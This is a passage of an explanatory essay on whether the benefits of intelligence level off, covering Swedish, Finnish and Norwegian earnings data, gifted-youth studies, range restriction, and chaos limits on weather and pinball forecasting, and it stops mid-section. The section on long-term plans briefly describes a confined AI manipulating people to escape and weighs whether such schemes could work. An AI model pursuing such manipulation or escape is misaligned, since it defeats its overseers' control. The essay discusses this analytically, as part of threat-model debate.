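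In 2021 the psychologists Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris tested whether the benefits of ability level off, using four long-running studies that followed representative samples totalling 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. They compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life, and checked whether a curve fitted better than a straight line. Most outcomes either improved with ability in a roughly straight line or were almost unrelated to it. Nearly all the curves were tiny or did not appear again in other cohorts or later surveys. On average, allowing for a curve explained an extra 0.1 per cent of the differences between people. They found no level at which more ability stopped helping or did harm.

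The 0.1 per cent figure is weaker evidence against a threshold than it looks. Suppose that an outcome rises steadily with ability up to an IQ of 120 and is flat from there on, and that a straight line explains 16 per cent of the differences between people. Adding a squared term would explain only about 0.26 per cent more, because so few people are above the bend. Even with a real threshold, then, the squared term would add little, but the curve should bend downwards consistently. The bends did not recur, which is better evidence against a threshold than their small size. Even a sample of 48,558 has only about 490 people in the top 1 per cent, so studies like these provide little evidence about the very top.

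### The Swedish plateau

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compares the average cognitive ability of Swedish men at different wage levels. Sweden used to test nearly all young men for military service, and its registers link their scores to later wages. Among 59,000 men, average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men who earned just less than them.

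Ability also levelled off among the most prestigious occupations, though less sharply. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability. Keuschnigg and colleagues, quoted in Fortune (2023), concluded that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability".

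An average IQ of 115 among the best-paid 1 per cent of a country is about what one should expect if ability and earnings are moderately correlated and the relationship never flattens. Suppose that ability and earnings, after a suitable rescaling of earnings, are jointly normal with correlation *r*. People whose earnings are *y* standard deviations above the mean then have an average ability *r* × *y* standard deviations above the mean, so average ability rises in a straight line with earnings. The top 1 per cent of earners are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in earnings, so with a correlation of 0.4 their average ability is 0.4 × 2.67 = 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 116.

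| Earnings group | Average earnings (standard deviations) | Average ability if *r* = 0.27 | Average ability if *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th to 90th percentile | 1.04 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 90th to 95th | 1.45 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 95th to 97th | 1.75 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 97th to 99th | 2.07 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Top 1 per cent | 2.67 | 0.72 | 1.07 |

A correlation of 0.4 is not especially low. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* gives a standardized coefficient, adjusted for family background, of 0.27 for income at age 29 among Americans first surveyed in 1979, and only 0.10 in an older group. Income at a single age is a noisy measure, so a figure based on many years of earnings should be higher.

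The modest scores of top earners are therefore evidence of a weak link between ability and pay, but a weak link can still be linear. The evidence of flattening is that scores stopped rising among the highest earners. If the link were linear, with a correlation of 0.4, average ability would rise by about half a standard deviation between the 90th-to-95th percentile group and the top 1 per cent. In Sweden it did not rise at all, and the men just below the top scored higher than a linear link predicts. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the top 1 per cent of the sample was about 590 men, enough to estimate their average to within roughly 0.04 standard deviations.

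### Ability at a given income and income at a given ability

Even a real plateau of this kind would not show that greater ability stops raising income. Keuschnigg and colleagues examined how able people are at each level of income, which is the right approach for judging whether top earners deserve their pay. Measuring the return to intelligence requires looking at how much people earn at each level of ability, and a graph of that can have a very different shape.

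In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, pay rises by £5,000 for every standard deviation of ability, without limit. A lottery then gives £1 million each to 1,000 of them, picked at random. The lottery winners are now the top 1 per cent of earners, and their average ability is the same as the population's. The next 1 per cent are the most able of everyone else, and their ability averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the population's. A graph of average ability against income would rise steeply and then fall sharply at the top. But an extra standard deviation of ability would still raise anyone's pay by £5,000, even the most able person's.

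Real careers involve something like this lottery. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the model behind the Swedish hypothesis, a simulation that Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published in 2012. Simulated people with different levels of skill go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. The people with the most successes turn out to be less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer. Very skilled people succeed often, but they are rare. Moderately skilled people are common, so a good number of them reach the top because they get lucky early and those successes lead to more.

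Luck can bend the line like this only if it builds on itself or if huge strokes of luck are more common than a normal curve allows. If luck also follows a normal curve, it only makes the line shallower, as in the table when the correlation drops from 0.4 to 0.27.

### No plateau in Finland or Norway

Finland also tests its conscripts, and the economist Marko Terviö looked for the same plateau there in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023). He used the same ages as the Swedish study and found a nearly identical pattern for the bottom 90 per cent of earners. Average ability was flat up to about the 40th percentile of earnings and rose from there. But in the top tenth, where the Swedish averages levelled off, the Finnish averages rose faster than they did at lower earnings.

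*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) compared Finland with Norway, using records on more than 350,000 men in each country, and found very similar results in the two. Men in the top 1 per cent of earnings scored on average one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than men in the bottom 1 per cent. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any men with the lowest scores were among the top earners. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* links the result to an earlier claim by the economist Tyler Cowen and Daniel Gross that the very top performers in almost any field are extremely smart.

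The result gives that claim only limited support. The top 1 per cent of earners is a much larger group than the very top performers, and the average Finn in it scored at the 80th percentile of the ability test, which is high but not extreme.

The steepening is also smaller than it looks, because the graph's horizontal axis shows percentiles of earnings, and even a linear relationship curves upwards near the top when plotted against percentiles. In Terviö's data, the average test percentile was about 60 for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, 68 for men at the 90th and 80 for the top 1 per cent. A linear relationship with a correlation of 0.4 would give about 60, 65 and 78. The Finnish figures are good evidence that there is no plateau, but they are close to what constant returns would produce.

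The spread of scores differs from what the simple model predicts. With a correlation of 0.4, the middle half of men's scores should span about 1.2 standard deviations at every level of earnings. In Finland, it spanned about 1.5 in the lower half of the earnings distribution and only 0.9 at the top. Very high earnings therefore seem harder to reach without high ability than the model implies, although a test with too few hard questions would also narrow the spread at the top.

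Terviö also plotted earnings against ability, which is the graph that matters most for returns. Average earnings rank rose almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, then slightly faster. The steepening was clearer with earnings in euros. An IQ of 120 is at about the 91st percentile, so the threshold hypothesis predicts a flat line above that point, where the Finnish line got steeper.

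### Why Sweden might differ

When Terviö replaced Finland's nine-band score with a much finer one, the shape of the relationship between scores and success hardly changed. The Swedish scores also put every man into one of nine bands, so their coarseness probably doesn't explain the shape there either. The Norwegian scores have nine bands too, according to *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*.

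Age is also an unlikely reason, because Terviö measured earnings at ages 35 to 45 to match the Swedish study, and using 35 to 40 made little difference. The definition of earnings is harder to rule out. The Finnish figures include income from a man's own business, and leaving it out changed little. But business owners can often take their income as capital gains instead of pay, and Terviö points out that the line between the two could matter much more among top earners than lower down. If the ablest Swedish owners did this more than others, they would be missing from the top of the wage distribution. The Finnish data also have a known flaw, but it would tend to hide a rise at the top, not produce one, because Statistics Finland replaces each wage in the top 1 per cent with the median of that group.

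The samples differ much more. Keuschnigg and colleagues began with 670,203 Swedish men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003. They kept the 59,387 (about 9 per cent) who had taken the test in years when nearly everyone did and who had a complete 11-year work record centred on age 40 (selection rules quoted in Wash Park Prophet, 2023). Terviö used whole Finnish birth cohorts. Requiring a complete 11-year record made little difference in Finland, so that rule probably does not explain why the results differ. Only the Swedish study chose men by the year they entered the labour market, which could easily change who is at the top. This seems the likeliest explanation, though it is a guess.

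One possible explanation Terviö suggests is how hard the men tried. Swedes took the test before military service, while Finns took it in their first weeks as soldiers. If many future top earners in Sweden did not try hard on the test, their scores would understate their ability. The Swedish test also covered 94 per cent of men, while the Finnish one covered only 80 per cent. But over 85 per cent of Finland's top earners took the test, and Terviö doubts that the few who did not could flatten the curve.

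The countries themselves could also differ, with family and luck mattering more at the top in Sweden. But Terviö could not think of a mechanism for this, and Norway's results agree with Finland's, which makes Sweden the exception among three rather similar countries. Other Swedish evidence also does not suggest that ability stops mattering at the top. Economists who linked enlistment tests to company records found that the median head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean. The heads of bigger companies stood out more from the population in their combined traits, including cognitive ability, than the heads of smaller ones.

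The results from all three countries are about men's pay. Women, other countries and other kinds of ability need separate research, as the University of Amsterdam (2023) says of the Swedish study.

### Differences within the top 1 per cent

The boldest prediction of the threshold hypothesis is that people far above the threshold should do equally well, whether their IQ is 137 or 160.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the early 1970s, can test this. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow argue that such a test needs an ability test hard enough to separate people at the top, a large sample, achievements rare enough to separate them too, and enough years for careers to develop. They argue that earlier research seemed to find a threshold because it did not meet these conditions. The study gave 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university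 entrance test meant for students about four years older. Children who would all have had near-perfect scores on a test for their own age got widely different scores on the SAT. Lubinski and Benbow estimate that more than a third of the whole range of human ability lies within the top 1 per cent.

Lubinski and Benbow divided over 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent, into four equal groups by their scores at 13. More than 25 years later, doctorates, scientific and literary publications, patents and high incomes were more common in the top quarter than in the bottom quarter. In the top quarter, 13.2 per cent had patents, compared with 4.8 per cent of the bottom quarter and about 1 per cent of the general population. Incomes in the top 5 per cent of the country went to 10.5 per cent of the top quarter and 4.8 per cent of the bottom quarter. The participants were in their mid-thirties,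 when few people have reached their highest pay.

Lubinski and Benbow also describe two groups who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before they turned 13, with estimated IQs of about 160 or more. Of the 320 in the precocious-youth study, 44 per cent earned doctorates and 7.5 per cent got tenure at a research-intensive university. Of 259 in a similar programme at Duke University, 37 per cent earned doctorates and 4.3 per cent got tenure at a university of this kind. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have a doctorate. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* summarises the overall finding: people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, and the balance between their mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicts which field they achieve it in.

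A reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's article relays the writer Erik Hoel's objection that about 95 per cent of participants in one of these studies had some form of accelerated schooling, so researchers were not observing the effects of talent alone. This is a good reason not to treat 44 per cent as the rate at which such children would earn doctorates without special help. It is a weaker objection to the comparison between quarters, because help that nearly all participants received cannot explain why some did better than others, unless the ablest received more or better help. Lubinski and Benbow report that similar differences remain after allowing for level of education and the standing of the university.

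Finnish data on inventors avoid most of this problem because they come from ordinary conscripts, not from a search for talented children. Terviö reports that the economist Philippe Aghion and three colleagues linked the conscripts' test scores to patent filings and found that the share of inventors kept rising up to the highest scores. About 7 per cent of men with the highest score on the visuospatial part of the test were inventors, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those below the median.

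### Why rare achievements rise so steeply

On these figures, the return to intelligence appears to increase at the top. If IQs in the precocious-youth study were distributed like the top 1 per cent of a normal curve, the bottom quarter of participants would have averaged about 136 and the top quarter about 147. The bottom quarter's patent rate was about 4 percentage points higher than the general population's, with a difference of some 36 IQ points between them. The top quarter's rate was over 8 percentage points higher than the bottom quarter's, with a difference of only 11 IQ points.

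A linear relationship between ability and achievement can also produce this pattern. Suppose again that ability and achievement are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.4, and that only people in the top 1 per cent of achievement earn a patent, a prize or a place in a history book.

| IQ | Average achievement (standard deviations) | Chance of reaching the top 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.6% |
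| 115 | 0.4 | 1.8% |
| 130 | 0.8 | 4.8% |
| 145 | 1.2 | 11.0% |

Each additional 15 IQ points raises average achievement by the same amount. But the last 15 raise the chance of reaching the threshold about five times as much as the first 15, because a much larger share of people at higher IQs are close to it. The model predicts a chance of about 7 per cent at an IQ of 136 and about 12 per cent at 147, not far from the actual patent rates of 4.8 and 13.2 per cent.

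Whether returns to ability are constant or increasing therefore depends on the outcome measured. Typical job performance rises roughly linearly with test scores. But inventions and discoveries come mainly from people above a high threshold of ability, so for a society that wants them, a few extra points at the top could be worth far more than the same points in the middle.

### How selection hides the benefit

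Ability often seems not to matter among groups such as scientists or the students of a selective university, even if it does. One reason is range restriction. The correlation between ability and success depends on how much people differ in ability as well as on how much ability affects success, so it shrinks in any group whose members have similar ability.

Suppose the correlation is *r* in the whole population, and a selected group has only a fraction *u* of the population's spread in ability. If the group was selected on ability alone and the relationship is a straight line, the correlation inside the group is

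*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Among people with IQs above 120, the standard deviation of IQ is about 41 per cent of that in the general population, which reduces a correlation of 0.4 to 0.17. In the top 1 per cent, the standard deviation is about 31 per cent of that in the general population, and the correlation falls to 0.13. An extra IQ point still brings the same benefit as it does in the general population. But a researcher who tested 50 people with IQs above 120 would get a statistically significant result only about one time in five, and might well conclude that ability doesn't matter at that level.

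Selecting people for their success can also easily mislead, as a recent review shows. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) combined data on more than 34,000 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers. It reports that outstanding children and outstanding adults are mostly different people. The difference looks especially stark for intelligence, where the top 1 per cent in childhood ability and the later top 5 per cent of earners are 99 per cent different people.

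The 99 per cent difference comes almost entirely from how it is calculated. Güllich and colleagues measure overlap by dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one. In a population of 10,000, there are 100 top scorers and 500 top earners. Even if every top scorer became a top earner, only 100 people would be in both groups, and the groups would still be 80 per cent different. With a correlation of 0.4, about 27 top scorers would become top earners, over five times as many as expected by chance, and the groups would be 95 per cent different. The actual figure suggests a correlation weaker than 0.4, but it comes from the precocious-youth participants in their mid-thirties, before most of them had reached their peak earnings.

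Güllich and colleagues make a similar point about sport. The odds of reaching senior international championships are about 49 times as high for young athletes who compete in the junior ones as for those who don't. Yet over 70 per cent of athletes who compete at the senior level never did so at the junior level, because far more young athletes are outside the junior elite than in it.

More surprisingly, they claim that among the very best adults, those who peaked highest had been worse than their rivals when young. Nobel laureates' early work had less impact than that of nominees who never won. The three top-ranked chess players of recent years were on average 48 rating points better at their peak than those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points worse at age 14. Taken at face value, these results imply that early brilliance is a drawback at the highest level.

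Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes a reply from the researcher Michel Nivard, who calls the negative link "the mechanical consequence of selection". Dice can show how this might work. If each scientist rolls one die for early work and one for later work, and a study includes only those whose total is at least 10, anyone who rolled a 4 for early work must have rolled a 6 for later work. Those who rolled a 5 for early work average 5.5 for later work, and those who rolled a 6 average 5. Early success seems to make later work worse, although the two rolls are independent.

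Güllich and colleagues argue that range restriction and regression to the mean cannot explain their results, because neither would turn a positive link into a negative one. They are right about those two effects, but selecting people on a mixture of early and later success can reverse the link, as in the dice example. This can happen only if early success helps people get into the sample. That is plausible for Nobel nominees, who may owe a nomination partly to an early reputation. It is less plausible for chess players, whose place in the comparison depends on their adult ranking, but that comparison includes only 24 players. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* tested the idea with simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics, and found that such patterns depend heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

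Most of the review by Güllich and colleagues is about early performance and training in a particular field. Even if they are right, their findings would be evidence against the benefits of specializing early more than against the benefits of intelligence. They found that the best adult performers had often practised other sports or worked in other disciplines when young, which would have slowed their early progress in the field where they later excelled.

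### Beyond the human range

The evidence against a threshold at an IQ of 120 is strong. It extends to people at about the 1-in-10,000 level of ability, though the samples there are smaller and the participants more unusual. It also makes a ceiling just above the human range unlikely for work such as science and invention, because the benefit of higher ability would normally begin to level off before it ran out, and the patent and publication figures show no leveling off among the most able people.

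Data on people may not reveal a ceiling far above the human range, because people may differ very little in intelligence on an absolute scale, which IQ does not provide. Suppose that the most able person is only 20 per cent more intelligent than the least able in some absolute unit, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of intelligence. Across the human range, the true curve would differ from a straight line by at most about 2 per cent of the total rise. No study of exam results or incomes could detect that bend. But extending the straight line to a mind 100 times as intelligent as the least able person would overestimate the benefit about twentyfold.

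Some of the human benefit would also not carry over, because it comes from being more able than other people. Everyone in these studies had a human lifespan, thought at roughly human speed and worked on problems that people had found worth attempting. Whether a far more intelligent mind would gain much depends on how much room for improvement its tasks leave, which comparisons between people cannot show.

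## Chaos and the limit on how far ahead anyone can predict

Many plans rely on knowing what will happen next, so a limit on prediction could also limit what intelligence achieves. Scientists can estimate how much forecasting could still improve, even for a mind far more intelligent than any human. The best-understood limit on prediction comes from chaos, in which a system magnifies tiny differences into large ones.

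### How a small error grows

Two nearly identical starting points in a chaotic system lead to very different outcomes. This sensitive dependence on initial conditions occurs even when the system follows exact rules and nothing in it is random. Suppose that a forecaster's measurement of the starting point is wrong by a small amount δ, and that the error grows at a steady rate λ, called the Lyapunov exponent. After a time *t* the error is

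*e*(*t*) = δe^(λ*t*)

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting *e*(*T*) = Δ and solving for *T* gives

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is the typical error of a guess based on long-run averages, *T* is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than such a guess.

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely then lengthens the forecast by about 20 days, because an error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Another 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement, or a millionfold in total. Heninger and Johnson (2023) call these "logarithmic returns" in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*.

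Logarithmic returns to precision need not mean logarithmic returns to intelligence. Precision depends largely on instruments, but a more intelligent forecaster could design better ones and get more information from the same readings. If each extra unit of intelligence halved the starting error, each would extend the forecast by two days, and the returns to intelligence would be constant.

The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the system's rules perfectly. Mistakes in the rules introduce new errors at every step, and those errors grow too, so even perfect measurements would not let the forecaster predict indefinitely far ahead.

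### When better measurements stop helping

If errors in a forecast grow at a steady rate, a forecaster can always predict further ahead by measuring more precisely. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere. Its motions range in size from gusts to jet streams, and the small ones change fastest. An error in measuring a gust soon becomes an error in the storm around it, and later in the whole weather system. Measuring smaller and smaller motions therefore extends the forecast by less and less time, because their errors spread to larger motions more quickly.

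A simple sum shows how this can produce a limit. For motions narrower than about 400 kilometres, the energy of the wind falls off with size in a way that, in the standard theory of turbulence, makes the lifetime of a swirl proportional to its width to the power of two-thirds. Each time the forecaster halves the width of the smallest swirl that the instruments can detect, the extra time gained is 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, of what the previous halving gained. If the first halving adds one day, the total gain from an endless series of halvings is

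1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … = 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 days

Among wider motions, energy falls off more steeply as size decreases than among narrower ones, so swirls of different widths last about equally long. Each halving of the smallest width that observations resolve therefore adds about the same amount of forecast time. As a result, the returns to precision are roughly logarithmic at first, but there is a limit to how far ahead precision can extend a forecast.

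In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) looked for this limit in ICON, a conventional weather model that solves physics equations. They ran sets of five forecasts with slightly different starting conditions, and varied the size of the differences from 100 per cent of the present uncertainty about the weather down to 0.1 per cent. They counted a forecast as useful until the spread between the five reached a quarter of its eventual maximum.

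Cutting the starting uncertainty from 100 to 10 per cent lengthened the forecast steadily, as the formula predicts. Below 10 per cent the gains shrank, and the forecast horizon levelled off at about 12 to 13 days. Tiny errors grew fastest in storm clouds, where they completely changed the simulated cloud pattern within 6 to 12 hours. Forecasters today start with errors too large for this rapid growth to matter much, so they could still gain several days before the horizon levels off.

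The exact limit is uncertain. The cut-off of a quarter is arbitrary, all the forecasts started on one date in June 2021, and the model's 20-kilometre grid was too coarse to represent individual thunderstorms. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites other simulations in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. It also traces the traditional limit of two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days, so the figure began as a rough guess. Lorenz's 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes, as he later acknowledged, but later models that include them have given limits only modestly longer than two weeks.

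### What better forecasting methods have gained

The range of useful weather forecasts has grown by about a day per decade since the 1980s. Heninger and Johnson guess that progress has been steady because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder. For example, if errors double every two days, each extra day of forecast requires a starting error about 30 per cent smaller.

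AI models have recently improved forecasts in another way. Most of them learn from about 40 years of past weather how one day's weather leads to the next, instead of solving equations from physics. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models beat the best physics-based ones for up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. An earlier estimate suggested that forecasting from past data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records, but it applied only to methods that look for a past day almost identical to today. Neural networks can instead combine lessons from many partly similar days.

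Current AI weather models are weak evidence that the two-week limit can be broken. Selz and Craig gave six AI models the same tiny starting differences they had given ICON. In some, the horizon kept lengthening by the same amount for each cut in starting error, as if the atmosphere had no limit. Others showed a limit, but it came from numerical noise, which in some cases vanished when the researchers used a different kind of processor. Selz and Craig conclude that physics-based models are more reliable on this question. Chen and colleagues found a similar failure in NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, whose small-scale errors did not grow as fast as expected. The three other AI models they tested began with small-scale errors already at their maximum size, so those runs are a weaker test.

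*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI weather models both forecast well and miss the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions. A network can learn the average effect of those motions on large-scale weather without tracking each one, so errors in them cannot spread.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail. The networks trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those from the networks trained on the least detailed data. The version of the AI model Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts of the real atmosphere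 for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version did so for only 2.0 days. That comparison is harder to interpret, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can add a mistake at each.

If this explanation is right, AI made better use of existing measurements, which is the kind of gain that more intelligence should bring. That gain came at forecast ranges well under the two-week limit. These models lack a butterfly effect, but that is not evidence that the real atmosphere lacks one.

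### Month-long forecasts made with hindsight

The 2025 paper by Vonich and Hakim is the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. They started GraphCast, an AI weather model, from the standard reconstruction of the weather on a past date and compared its forecast with what happened. They then calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the ten-day error by an average of 86 per cent. For a smaller set of 61, they optimized the starting conditions over 32 days, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33.

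The changes were about as large as the usual errors in such reconstructions. Vonich and Hakim therefore argued that a realistic starting point can lead to an accurate forecast a month ahead, and that small-scale errors may only weakly affect large-scale weather. But they found each starting point using the weather they were trying to forecast, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time.

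The changes also seemed to be partly making up for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave Pangu-Weather the same starting conditions, its error at day four fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

A follow-up by the same researchers seems to weaken the month-long result further. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal parameters separately for each of 36 forecasts. This reduced the error about as much as adjusting the starting conditions had. Changing 1,536 parameters, about 0.004 per cent of the total, cut the error at day ten by 71 per cent. Evidently a researcher who knows the outcome can fit it very closely without finding out what was wrong with the original forecast. Chaos may make this easier, since many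 small changes have large effects and some of them will push the forecast in the right direction.

Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that the 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit, because they cannot fully separate real corrections from overfitting. Their experiments leave open the possibility that large-scale weather can be predicted a month ahead, but the better-supported estimate is still two to three weeks.

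### From pinball to long-term plans

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue against the idea that a superintelligence could do almost anything. A superintelligence could do little better than people at some tasks, either because people already do them almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or because no intelligence could do them well. Heninger and Johnson count long-range forecasts of chaotic systems among the tasks that no intelligence could do well, and conclude that such systems offer diminishing returns to intelligence.

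In AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks, each with radius *R* = 2 centimetres and at least *L* = 5 centimetres from the others. Because the disks are curved, a ball whose path is off by a small distance *d* hits a disk at an angle that is off by at least *d*/*R* radians. The bounce doubles the error in angle. When the ball reaches the next disk, its path is off by at least 2*Ld*/*R*, or five times *d*.

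Twelve bounces multiply an error by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 centimetres, which is enough to make the ball miss a disk entirely. Here is how many bounces it takes for errors of different sizes to reach 2 centimetres:

| Starting error | Bounces |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 4 |
| 0.001 millimetres | 7 |
| Width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) | 12 |
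| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 22 |

The uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics would allow an 80-gram pinball moving at a metre per second to be placed with a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres. Heninger says the principle limits precision to the width of an atom, which is too strict for something so heavy. But real disks are made of atoms and could never be smooth to 10⁻¹⁷ metres, so 12 bounces is still a reasonable practical limit. Even if they could be, ten million times more precision would add only ten bounces.

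The reasoning about pinball also applies to plans that depend on a long chain of exact events. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes stories in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that no human could have foreseen. If people's behaviour is chaotic, no amount of intelligence would make such a plan reliable. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but it is unknown whether the brain as a whole magnifies tiny differences.

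A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that it would be crazy to expect exact forecasts of someone's thoughts days ahead in any case. Most manipulation does not need such forecasts. A fraudster can make a living by knowing that one person in a hundred will answer an email, even without knowing who will.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply a similar argument to strategy. For short-term questions, a skilled forecaster does much better than someone with a simple rule of thumb. As the horizon lengthens, the best possible forecast gets worse, until the rule of thumb does just as well. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to have a large advantage in engineering, where people can judge a design soon after it is finished, and a much smaller one in running a company or a country. They doubt that a firm run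 entirely by AI would have much of an edge over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish test scores. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, top leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. But, as with top earners, the average score of people in a job does not show how much a higher score would help them. Company heads' scores also rise with company size, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument if bigger companies need longer-term plans.

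### Getting results without long forecasts

Chaos limits people too, yet they still build bridges, cure diseases and run companies for decades. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would count just as much against human achievement. How much greater intelligence would help depends on how much predictable structure people have not yet found, which cannot be determined from chaos theory. Many useful systems are not chaotic, and in some chaotic ones errors grow so slowly that they hardly matter. Errors in the predicted orbits of the inner planets take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so astronomers can easily predict where the planets will be next century.

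Averages can also be predictable when the details are not. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns, but they point out that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably. Noise and missing information further limit forecasts of elections and individual lives.

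Another commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggested that a good plan can also avoid relying on anything unpredictable. Heninger notes that professional pinball players do this by catching the ball with the flippers, aiming it up a high-scoring ramp, and keeping it away from the chaotic parts of the board. Heninger treats this as a sign of the limits on skill, but a commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually works this way.

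Frequent correction avoids the limit more directly. The 12-bounce limit applies to a player who launches the ball and never touches it again. If the player could measure the ball's path to within 0.1 millimetres and nudge it back on course before every bounce, the error would grow to only about 0.5 millimetres before the next correction. The ball could then bounce between the disks for as long as the player liked. In general, someone who can measure and correct a system more than once per prediction horizon does not need to predict further ahead.

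This matters for Barak and Edelman's argument, because companies revise their plans all the time. Suppose two firms can each see only a month ahead, but one makes slightly better decisions and grows by 1 per cent more each month. After ten years it will be 3.3 times as large as its rival, even though neither could have forecast anything about the tenth year. The advantage of better short-term thinking does not fade over time if it compounds. Barak and Edelman could reply that a human chief executive with AI advisers would make the same monthly decisions. But human leaders could then keep up only by following the AI's advice on most things, and the return to intelligence would still be large.

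Tiny pushes are sometimes enough to control a chaotic system. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to hold such a system on a regular path. A chaotic system keeps passing close to steady states or repeating cycles, but drifts away because small deviations grow. Their method is to wait until the system is near the desired path and then adjust one of its settings just enough to cancel the deviation.

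A simple model of an animal population shows how small a change can control a chaotic system. Each year's population, as a share of the maximum, is *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*), where *x* is last year's share and *r* sets the growth rate. With *r* = 3.9 the population is chaotic. It would stay at 0.744 if it started exactly there, but any small deviation grows about 1.9 times a year. If *x* is too high by 0.001, the deviation will exceed 0.1 within eight years. Raising *r* from 3.90 to 3.91 for one year, while the deviation is still 0.001, cancels almost all of it. The controller has to forecast only one year ahead. Such a small change is enough because the population is so sensitive to small differences, which is also why longer forecasts fail.

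Control of this kind requires accurate measurements and a way to push the system. We have both for laboratory devices but not yet for the weather. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) reports that small changes with the right spatial pattern strongly altered the forecast tracks of tropical cyclones, in both an AI model and a physics-based one. But an unnoticed measurement error of the same size and pattern would alter the forecast track just as much. Steering a real cyclone would therefore require measuring the surrounding air with errors smaller than those changes, and a machine that could move enough of that air.

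## Noise, missing information and forecasts of human affairs

Chaos is only one reason forecasts of elections, prices and individual lives fail. Forecasters also lack facts that someone could have recorded, and some of the events that decide an outcome happen only after the forecast. A more intelligent forecaster can get more out of the available facts, but only up to a limit. The gain from greater intelligence depends on how close people already are to that limit.

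### Reducible and irreducible error

A forecaster who knows some facts *X* and has to predict a number *Y* does best, on average, by giving the mean of *Y* among all cases with the same facts. Call this best forecast *m*(*X*). The average squared error of any other forecast *f*(*X*) then has two parts:

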